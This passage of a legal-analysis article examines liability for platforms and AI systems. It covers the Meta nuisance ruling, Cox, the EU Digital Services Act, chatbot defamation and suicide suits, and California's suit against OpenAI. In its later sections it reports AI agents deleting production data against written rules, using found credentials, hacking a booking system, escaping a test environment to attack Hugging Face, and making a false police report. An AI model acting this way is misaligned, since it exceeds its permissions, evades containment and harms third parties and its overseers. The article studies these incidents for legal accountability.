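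Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second claim, that the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to everyone. His ruling, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), describes what Meta's own staff had found:

- A 2018 report identified autoplay, endless scrolling and some notifications as "addictive-like", according to witnesses.
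- A June 2019 document on Instagram said that 26% of the accounts it recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children to abuse them, belonged to teenagers.
- A May 2020 presentation, drawing on nearly 80 of the company's studies, called teenagers "very vulnerable" because the part of the brain that supplies judgment is still developing.
- In October 2020 an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the adult–minor connections that broke the rules.
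- An August 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use.

These documents are strong evidence of what Meta knew, but weaker evidence of how much harm it did, especially to mental health. Knowing that teenagers struggle to put an app down does not establish that it made them depressed. The state relied on its experts to show that harm, including Zachary Ward, who estimated that 21% of New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 with a mental health problem would not have had it without social media.

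Ward drew on a 2023 student survey and other research. He adjusted for other causes, but only those recorded in the survey. A survey taken at one time also can't easily show whether social media made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers used it more. Another state expert, Jean Twenge, answered this with experiments in which people who cut back on social media became less lonely and depressed. Ward's figure also covers every platform, and Meta's are not the most popular. In 2024, half of American teenagers used Instagram daily, while 73% used YouTube daily.

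Three experts for Meta testified that the research does not definitively establish that social media causes mental illness. Biedscheid thought they had considered too little of the evidence. He accepted that abuse, poverty and a shortage of care also harm the state's teenagers, and that social media helps isolated people find one another. But he found that Meta had contributed substantially to the crisis.

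Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory to argue that a court can make the owner clean up the pollution but cannot close the plant. Judge Biedscheid adopted the comparison and treated the harm to children as the pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment. He cut the state's proposed 15-year plan to five years and reduced the amount to reflect Meta's market share, because other companies were also responsible. He also restricted how adults can contact minors and barred Meta's chatbots from romantic conversations with minors. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that the order includes a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, applies only in New Mexico and faces an appeal.

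The ruling is least clear about where design ends and publishing begins. Biedscheid cited *Lemmon* and *Anderson* in rejecting Section 230 as a defense, because the state was suing over features. But he refused to make Meta change infinite scroll or autoplay, partly because they directly affect how content appears and an order to change them might violate Section 230 or the First Amendment. He treated the same features as design when he decided liability and as something close to publishing when he chose the remedy. He left the features to legislators, adding that making only one company change them could unreasonably damage its ability to compete.

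### Cox keeps its customers

On the day of the Los Angeles verdict, the Supreme Court ruled for the internet provider Cox, which had lost to record labels at trial. A monitoring firm had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices linking its customers to pirated music. Cox issued warnings and suspended some accounts, but the labels argued that it kept repeat infringers because they paid their bills, while it disconnected customers who didn't pay. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), a jury awarded the labels $1 billion. An appeals court then ordered a new trial on the amount, and Cox feared a verdict of up to $1.5 billion.

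All nine justices sided with Cox. Thomas wrote the opinion, as he had in *Taamneh*. It holds that a provider is liable for helping its customers infringe copyright "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A copyright owner can prove this intent in two ways, by showing that the company actively encouraged infringement, as Grokster did, or that it sold a service tailored to infringement. Knowing about particular infringers and continuing to serve them is not enough. According to the American Intellectual Property Law Association's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept the older test, which asks whether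 a company materially contributed to the infringement.

The decision removes much of the pressure on internet providers to cut off repeat infringers. The DMCA safe harbor requires providers to have a policy of cutting them off, but a company has little use for a safe harbor if it would not be liable without one. A good argument for the result is that disconnecting a household over one person's downloads also cuts off everyone else in the home. But copyright owners now have to pursue the infringers themselves.

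*Cox* strengthens the neutral-service argument well beyond *Sony v. Universal*, because Sony lost contact with its customers after the sale, while Cox had a continuing relationship with them and could have disconnected them at any time. The ruling itself applies only to copyright, although Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* describes possible effects on social media and generative AI. It does little to help Meta in the design cases, because *Cox* and *Taamneh* limit liability for helping someone else do wrong, and Kaley and New Mexico accused Meta of doing wrong itself.

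### The European Union adds duties to the safe harbor

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, keeps the 2000 directive's safe harbor for hosts and its ban on general monitoring duties. It also requires a platform to tell users why it removed their posts and usually to let them appeal.

Each year, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks that their design and algorithms create, including risks to children, public health and elections. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual revenue.

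If a video app recommends choking stunts to ten-year-olds, the safe harbor may still protect it from liability for a video it did not know was illegal. But the Commission can fine the company for failing to assess or reduce the danger, even if no child has been hurt. It does not have to prove that the app injured a particular person, which is the hardest part of an American design case. Parents whose child is injured can seek compensation for a breach of the Act, but they must prove that the breach caused the injury. The weakness of this system is that companies assess their own risks first, and regulators then have to find what they left out.

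On December 5, 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, formerly Twitter. It found that X's blue checkmarks misled users, because anyone could buy one without a meaningful identity check. It also found that X's public database of advertisements was inadequate and that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. None of these findings concerned an illegal post. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok had broken the Act through addictive design, including infinite scroll and autoplay. Six months later, Biedscheid left those two features to legislators.

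## 2022–2026: AI companies defend what their models say and decide

A social network sued over a harmful post can usually point to the person who wrote it, but a chatbot company's own software composes the harmful text. AI companies and the businesses that use their models have therefore tried new versions of the tool-provider defense. Some disown the output, some argue that users should have known better, and some blame the user or the customer.

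### "We are not liable for the chatbot"

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduced fare after traveling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page that said Air Canada did not accept such claims after the trip. Moffatt paid full price both ways and applied for the refund within a week, but the airline refused.

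According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". People often retell the case as if Air Canada itself had called the chatbot a separate legal entity. Rivers considered the chatbot part of the airline's website, and Air Canada responsible for everything on it.

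Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

Moffatt v. Air Canada is a weak precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never produced. But a better lawyer would have had trouble defending the airline's main argument, that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. Even if a chatbot were like a legal agent, a business is normally liable for what its legal agents tell customers while doing their jobs. Nobody in the case asked who had built the chatbot. Moffatt had paid Air Canada, and any claim the airline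 had against a supplier was a separate matter.

### "Users know it can be wrong"

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation over an answer ChatGPT gave a journalist named Riehl. Riehl had asked for a summary of a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The summary falsely described Walters as accused of embezzling the foundation's money.

In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three reasons, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog that quotes the order at length. One reason was that Riehl had not believed the answer. He had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had read OpenAI's repeated warnings, and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The judge held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact without checking.

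Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing it would make things up. The judge replied that this would make a developer liable for every error however careful it was, which is strict liability. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and Walters offered nothing to rebut him. Walters also admitted he had suffered no loss.

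Goldman thought little could be learned from such a poor case. He pointed out that if warnings are enough to defeat defamation claims, nobody will be able to bring one over a chatbot's errors. He also noted that OpenAI is large enough to more or less set the industry standard that courts would measure it against.

Google used a similar argument in Germany and lost. When people typed a Munich publisher's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". Anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, an AI-written summary above the search results. It began with "Yes", linked the publisher to dubious business practices and subscription traps, and advised readers what to do about them. The AI had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The summary's leading source was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

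The publisher and one of its subsidiaries complained by email on February 2, 2026. Google answered that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. Three weeks later it asked for more information. The two companies went to court, and on May 28 the regional court, LG München I (2026), issued an interim injunction barring Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

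German law distinguishes between someone who directly interferes with another's rights and someone who only contributes to the interference. Search engines normally belong to the second group, so they must act only after learning of an obvious violation. Google argued that it was still just displaying other people's information. The court disagreed because the overview answered the question in its own words and structure and contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the algorithms that produced them. For the same reason, Google could not use the EU's safe harbor for hosts.

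Google's lawyers then argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The court compared users who read only the overview to people who read only the front page of a magazine. A publisher is liable for a misleading headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The court added that the overviews would be much less useful if users had to check every link, and usefulness was Google's reason for offering them.

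The American and German courts reached different results largely because they asked different questions.

| | *Moffatt* | *Walters* | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who read the false text | A customer with no reason to doubt it | A journalist who doubted it | Anyone searching for the publisher |
| What might have alerted the reader | A link to the correct rule | Repeated warnings about errors | Links to sources, but no warning in the text |
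| Did the claimant have to prove fault? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the claimant wanted | A partial refund | Damages, despite no loss | An order to stop |
| Did the defense work? | No | Yes | No |

The warnings reached Riehl, not Walters, who was a bystander much like the pedestrian in the delivery example. They still counted against Walters because defamation depends on what readers believe. If Riehl had believed the accusation and published it, OpenAI could still have argued that it had taken reasonable care, but its first argument would have been far weaker. The Munich court assumed that an average user takes the answer at face value, and the publishers did not need to show that Google had been careless.

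Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court decided for Google in a trademark case. A perfume company had objected to AI Overviews that recommended cheaper "scent twins" of its products. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the Berlin overviews largely stayed within the search results and linked a source for each statement, so the court thought users would see them as search results and not as Google's own advertising. The law firm thinks the two rulings are compatible. On this view, the further a company's AI goes beyond its sources, the more likely the company is to be liable as the author.

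Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) is more favorable to Google. Search engines have long ranked and organized information automatically, and treating every summary as Google's own statement could make Google suppress too much. This overblocking argument is weaker here than it was for AOL because, as the Munich court pointed out, Google can compare its summary with the source pages. AOL had no way to check whether a stranger's post was true.

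Google planned to appeal the Munich ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). A related case may settle the question sooner, because an appeals court in Hamm imposed a similar duty under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*).

### "Output is protected speech and not a product"

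Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. For months he had been talking to chatbots on Character.AI, mostly ones that played characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on similar technology. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let nearly all of her claims go ahead, accepting her allegations as true at that stage.

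Character Technologies argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the characters said, a defense that could have ended the whole case. The court agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but asked why words assembled by a language model count as speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has held the First Amendment protects, but did not explain how they were alike. The court was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage".

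It relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question in an earlier case about whether a company that leaves a decision to an AI has itself chosen to express anything. The Munich court similarly accepted that Google could claim free speech rights, but gave them little weight because an algorithm had produced the overview and it did not express anyone's conviction.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the free speech group FIRE called the Florida court's analysis cursory. The criticism has some merit, since a reader's interest in a text does not obviously depend on how the text was produced. But the company had to make that argument, and the court thought it had made little effort to do so.

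Character Technologies also argued that the app was a service, so product liability did not apply. The court disagreed, citing the Florida ruling that treated Lyft's app as a product. It let Garcia sue over design choices, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' imitation of human hesitation, but not over the ideas or expressions in the app. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because a character's "Uhm" is both a design choice and text.

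The claims against Google matter most for the AI supply chain because Google did not run the app. In Florida, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into a product and made that product defective by doing so. Garcia alleged that the app's underlying model began at Google, and that Google supplied computing power that the product could not have existed without. The court thought these allegations were enough. It would not have been enough to allege that Character Technologies used technology that Google had published for anyone to use.

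The court also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies do wrong. Google's researchers had warned that people would read too much into a chatbot's words. The defendants in *Twitter v. Taamneh* had defeated a similar claim because they had treated Islamic State like any other user, but Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies.

Google denied making any component of the Character.AI app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. If courts follow the ruling that let the suit proceed, a model provider that sells the same access to everyone is better protected against a claim of knowing assistance than against a claim that its model was a defective component, because the second claim doesn't require customization or knowledge.

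No jury or appeals court tested any of this. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the suit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies agreed in principle to settle several similar suits at the same time (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026).

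### "The user broke our terms"

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and steered him away from his family. In its November answer, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that any harm came at least partly from his "misuse" of ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms barred anyone under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent, and barred users from discussing self-harm or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI also asserted that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

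Unlike the speech defense, this one does not deny that the law applies to OpenAI. It is part of an allocation dispute, in which OpenAI tries to shift liability to the user. It is weak as a contract argument because California generally lets minors cancel their contracts. Under product liability law, misuse can clear a manufacturer completely only if the manufacturer could not have foreseen it, and a company that writes a rule against discussing self-harm has plainly thought about people doing so. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce the damages the company pays.

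OpenAI's better argument is probably that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death, since its answer to the lawsuit also stated that he had thought about suicide for years before using it. But the answer only states what OpenAI hopes to prove, and the terms of service would not help it against a bystander who never accepted them.

### "We only supply software to employers"

Workday sells software that companies use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used it, and all of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination. Workday replied that it was not his employer and that its customers made the hiring decisions.

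US discrimination laws define an employer to include its legal agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that Workday could qualify as a legal agent of the employers that used its software. Employers traditionally reject applicants themselves. Mobley, a rejected applicant, had alleged that they handed this job to Workday, whose software recommended some candidates and screened out others. As evidence that no person was involved, he cited a rejection that arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet, who does not become a legal agent when an employer uses the spreadsheet to sort candidates. She dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency because Mobley had not alleged that it found workers for its customers.

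This reverses the usual agency argument. Passengers call Uber's drivers its legal agents so that the company will have to pay for the drivers' wrongs, whereas Mobley called Workday the legal agent of its customers so that the supplier would be liable for its own part in a decision. Lin's test gives suppliers an awkward incentive, because the more of the decision their software makes, the more it is worth buying and the harder it is to call a tool.

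In May 2025 Lin let Mobley's age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged 40 or older whom Workday's software had screened since September 2020. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. In July Lin extended the group to people screened with HiredScore, AI software that Workday had bought. Her certification of the group was preliminary, so Workday could ask her to undo it once the parties had exchanged evidence. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated.

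### Section 230 and generated text

Neither the Georgia nor the Florida ruling was based on Section 230, but OpenAI listed it among its defenses in the Raine case. The law protects a company only from liability for information that someone else provided, so whether it protects a chatbot's owner depends on who wrote the chatbot's answer.

Supporters of immunity argue that a model rearranges other people's writing in response to a user's request. Courts have protected some automated rearranging. In 2016 a federal appeals court held Google immune after a search preview joined the end of a child indecency case to the name of Colin O'Kroley, whose unrelated case came next in a list. The preview was badly misleading, but every word in it came from someone else's page. Supporters also worry that without immunity, only the richest companies could afford to offer a chatbot that answers questions about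 real people.

The argument against immunity is stronger, at least for invented facts. No page accused Walters of embezzlement, and Riehl did not ask ChatGPT to make up an accusation. Under the Roommates.com test, a site loses immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, and here the model contributed all of it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at the *Gonzalez* hearing in 2023 that AI-generated text goes beyond choosing or digesting other people's content. The law's two main authors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said they don't think it covers generative AI.

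Immunity would also leave some victims with nobody to sue. The Munich court noted that the publisher could not have sued the websites Google drew on, because they had never made the false claims. Kenneth Zeran, by contrast, could at least try to find the person who posted the hoax.

A chatbot that accurately quotes a defamatory web page is a closer case, since the defamatory statement came from the page. Courts might then grant immunity for some sentences of an answer but not others, just as Roommates.com kept its immunity for only part of its site.

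### What California's AB 316 rules out

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred one defense in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. A company that "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Those three verbs roughly match the model provider, the orchestrator and the deployer, so none of them can use this defense.

Under the law, the injured person still has to prove negligence, a defect or whatever else the claim requires. The company keeps its other defenses and can argue that its AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was more at fault.

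Air Canada's argument, as Rivers understood it, would be barred in California. OpenAI could still argue that a user misused ChatGPT, and a supplier like Workday could argue that its customer made the decision.

The hardest cases will involve foreseeability. A developer is not allowed to tell a jury that its model acted on its own, but it can offer evidence that no reasonable developer would have predicted what the model did. Those two arguments can sound nearly identical when the software gives different answers to the same question.

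## 2025–2026: AI agents cause harm and each party points to another

Because AI agents can act on other people's computers, they can cause a kind of harm that chatbots cannot. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, a man in Australia wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full. The agent he sent to get one allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and took a place away from someone else. The man had not asked for a hack, and the company behind the agent probably did not know about the class. Two incidents in 2026 raised the same problem at a much larger scale.

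### PocketOS and the deleted data

PocketOS sells booking software to car rental businesses. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted its production data, the live records its customers relied on. The founder, Jer Crane, soon published his account. He had been using Cursor, a programming tool that turns other companies' models into coding agents, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. The agent was doing routine work on a test version of the system when it hit a problem with its login details. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host, using an access token (a password for software) that it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live data and its backups.

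Crane said the project's written rules barred the agent from taking destructive steps unasked. He blamed Cursor, which had advertised protection against such commands, and Railway, which had let a single request erase both the data and the backups. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that the deletion request had valid credentials and the platform had carried it out. This is a very pure form of the tool-provider defense. But Railway also recovered the data and changed its system so that such deletions no longer take effect immediately.

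| Party | What it controlled | Its best argument for blaming someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model provider | How readily the model takes an irreversible step when it is unsure | It did not choose which tools and passwords the agent could reach |
| Cursor, orchestrator | Which actions the agent could take without asking | The customer left a powerful token where the agent could find it |
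| PocketOS, deployer | Where it kept the token, and whether it had backups elsewhere | It had forbidden the action in writing, and believed the token only managed web domains |
| Railway, cloud host | What a token could do, and how quickly a deletion became final | The request was properly authorized |

The case is hard because all four arguments have some truth in them. Railway was probably the least-cost avoider for this loss, since one delay built into its system protects every customer from careless agents and careless humans. That doesn't settle who was liable, because a court would ask whether each company took reasonable care and what their contracts said.

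The rental businesses were in a worse legal position than the pedestrian in the delivery example because they had lost bookings rather than been physically hurt. Most American states do not let people recover purely financial losses from a careless company they have no contract with. The businesses could complain to PocketOS, which would then have to pursue its own suppliers. Recovering the data removed most of the loss and most of the reason to sue.

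The parties blamed one another much less in July 2025, when an agent made by the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of a project run by the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told the agent to change nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the platform would separate test databases from live ones. Replit built the agent and ran the database, so it had few other companies to blame.

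### Hugging Face: a victim with no deployer in between

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, for about two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in an August report that its models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

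OpenAI had trained these models, given them tools and set them to work, so it was model provider, orchestrator and deployer at once. The usual tool-provider defense depends on someone else having used the tool, but no customer had bought these models or given them a task on behalf of a business. Hugging Face had not accepted any terms of service that could shift the loss to it.

OpenAI could still argue that it had not foreseen the attack, that the attack did little damage, or that the law does not cover what a company does in its own laboratory. It could also say that its competitors have the same problem, and this became its main public answer.

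### California sues OpenAI

State officials acted first. In August, a coalition of attorneys general demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition says OpenAI released the experimental model, but the agents had escaped from testing. The difference matters legally because product liability normally applies to products that a company has put on the market.

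California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month and sued on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and uses two legal theories.

1. **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments with constant oversight, and that this was misleading.
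2. **Public nuisance.** The state alleges that OpenAI's way of testing endangers anyone who uses a computer connected to the internet, and that a court should make it stop. New Mexico used the same theory against Meta.

Neither theory requires the state to show that OpenAI owed Hugging Face anything, or that the law on employees and legal agents applies to an AI agent.

The complaint's introduction is mostly about foreseeability. Bonta alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately removes or omits them when it experiments. He also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, that agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026), OpenAI's agents had also entered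 the systems of dozens of other organizations, taken data from Australian government websites and gained administrator access to key systems at OpenAI itself.

The most damaging allegation is that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure the company itself gave the state's investigators. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. A judge who believes this will find it hard to accept that the attack surprised OpenAI. But a loss of control can be minor, and the state says OpenAI refused to provide details, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the incidents resembled the attack on Hugging Face.

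Bonta also told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," according to Wells's *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (2026). AB 316 already bars that defense in California lawsuits, and the state describes talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction that hides a series of human decisions.

The state wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, restitution and the profits from the alleged violations. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each person misled by OpenAI's statements about safety, and there were a million of them in California, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. New Mexico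 reached $375 million against Meta by counting 75,000 violations.

Hugging Face would need its own claim to recover the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. Restitution returns money that a defendant wrongly obtained, and OpenAI didn't obtain any from Hugging Face by attacking it.

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem all the leading AI labs have found in their own models, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026). Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that since July the company had published a technical report and an independent report, and had strengthened its safeguards, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

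The reply spreads the blame across the industry rather than shifting it to a customer or a supplier, and this is a weak legal defense. American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. In a 1932 case, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs had them. Because every lab knows about the problem, the state can also more easily show that OpenAI could have foreseen it. OpenAI has a better point about remedies, since a court order that binds one company would restrict its research while its competitors continue theirs. Judge Biedscheid had a similar worry about making only Meta change its feeds.

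Four nonprofits had meanwhile jointly sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they accuse the companies of breaking the law that Bonta is using. Their examples include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and an Anthropic model's false report to the Philadelphia police. They ask only for an injunction. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property through the practice they complain about.

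The nuisance claim is the more ambitious part of Bonta's suit. Nuisance law fits a continuing danger better than a past event, which is probably why the state stresses that OpenAI is still testing increasingly capable models. If the state wins, a judge will have to decide what safe testing requires. Biedscheid could at least draw on Meta's own studies of its users, but standards for containing AI agents are new, and OpenAI knows far more about its own experiments than the court does.

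### Does the law cover testing at all?

The European Commission has also been looking into the escapes, and by mid-October 2026 it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

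Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply because it exempts research, testing and development on AI models before they go on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models that OpenAI had not released. This is a new way to deny that a law covers a company. Uber said it was in a different line of business from the one the law regulated. Under the research argument, OpenAI is in the regulated business, but the rules do not apply until its models go on the market.

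The exemption makes sense for ordinary research, which can't hurt anyone until it leaves the laboratory, but it fits badly when an experiment itself attacks an outside party. The Act does not exempt testing "in real world conditions". Hugging Face's servers are in the real world, but the Act uses that phrase for tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI meant to keep this one inside.

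The Commission probably has a better argument elsewhere in the Act, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from a model's development. This duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The companies can answer that the duty starts only once a particular model is on the market. The outcome may depend on whether an experimental model counts as a new model or as a later version of one already on the market.

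The United States has no special law for AI testing, and this works against OpenAI. Bonta is using a general statute on business practices and the centuries-old doctrine of nuisance, and neither exempts research.

### Acts that would be crimes if a person did them

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorization. The fitness class is an example of what can happen when an AI agent, rather than a person, gains unauthorized access.

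1. **If the man hacks the booking system himself,** he intended the access, and he has broken the law.
2. **If he asks an employee to book the class and she hacks the system,** she has broken the law. He may also have to pay for the damage under vicarious liability.
3. **If his AI agent hacks the system,** the agent is not a person and can't commit a crime. The man intended only to get into a class. The developer did not intend anything about the class at all.

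In the third case, no human has committed a wrong that vicarious liability could assign to someone else. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law in Houston, fears that an agent may do something for which a person would be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc's *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting).

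The hacking law also lets victims sue for money, but they have to prove a violation, which again raises the question of intent. The statute also bars claims over negligent software design, and a model provider would certainly cite that rule.

Weil's "no one" is too strong when somebody was careless, because state negligence law does not require intent. A victim could argue that the developer should have contained its agent, or that the user should have watched it. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts think AI is socially useful, so victims would have to prove negligence while the industry is still working out what reasonable care means. Anat Lior, also a law professor, was more optimistic about proving fault. She compared an AI system to a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault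 without examining the software.

The gap is therefore widest when the developer and the user were both careful, or when the loss is purely financial. It can narrow over time, because courts sometimes treat a person as intending a result that he knew was practically certain to follow, and a company that has already lost control of its agents 80 times has more reason to expect it to happen again. But a company can expect another agent to escape without knowing that it will attack Hugging Face. Napster lost largely because it knew about specific wrongdoing, while eBay, which won, knew only about the general problem. AI developers will probably rely on the same distinction.

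### Recklessness, strict liability or the courts as they are

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the rule on intent. Hawley announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on September 29, 2026, and chaired a hearing on AI agents the next day. The two had introduced the bill by October 1, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

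Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley's plan would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Criminal penalties for hacking would clearly apply to AI companies, or to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Stanciuc describes the developer's duty differently, as putting reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. The difference matters because recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk, which is harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable care.

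Republican senators at the hearing mostly objected on other grounds, and Rick Scott and Joni Ernst warned against falling behind China. A more specific problem is that the bill, as Hawley described it, has only two categories, design and deployment, for a chain that can contain three or four companies. Cursor designs an agent, but it also deploys Anthropic's model. If a Cursor customer's agent broke into someone else's system, Anthropic could call that reckless deployment and Cursor could call it reckless design. The bill would settle whether the law covers such an attack, but the companies would still be left to argue over who had done what.

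Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further in October with a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

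The economic case for strict liability is strong for testing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a developer takes every reasonable precaution and one test in 100 still causes $50,000 of damage to an outsider. Each test then costs outsiders $500 on average. A test worth only $200 to the developer is a net loss to society, but under a negligence rule the developer runs it anyway, because it owes nothing for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay the $500 itself, so it skips the test.

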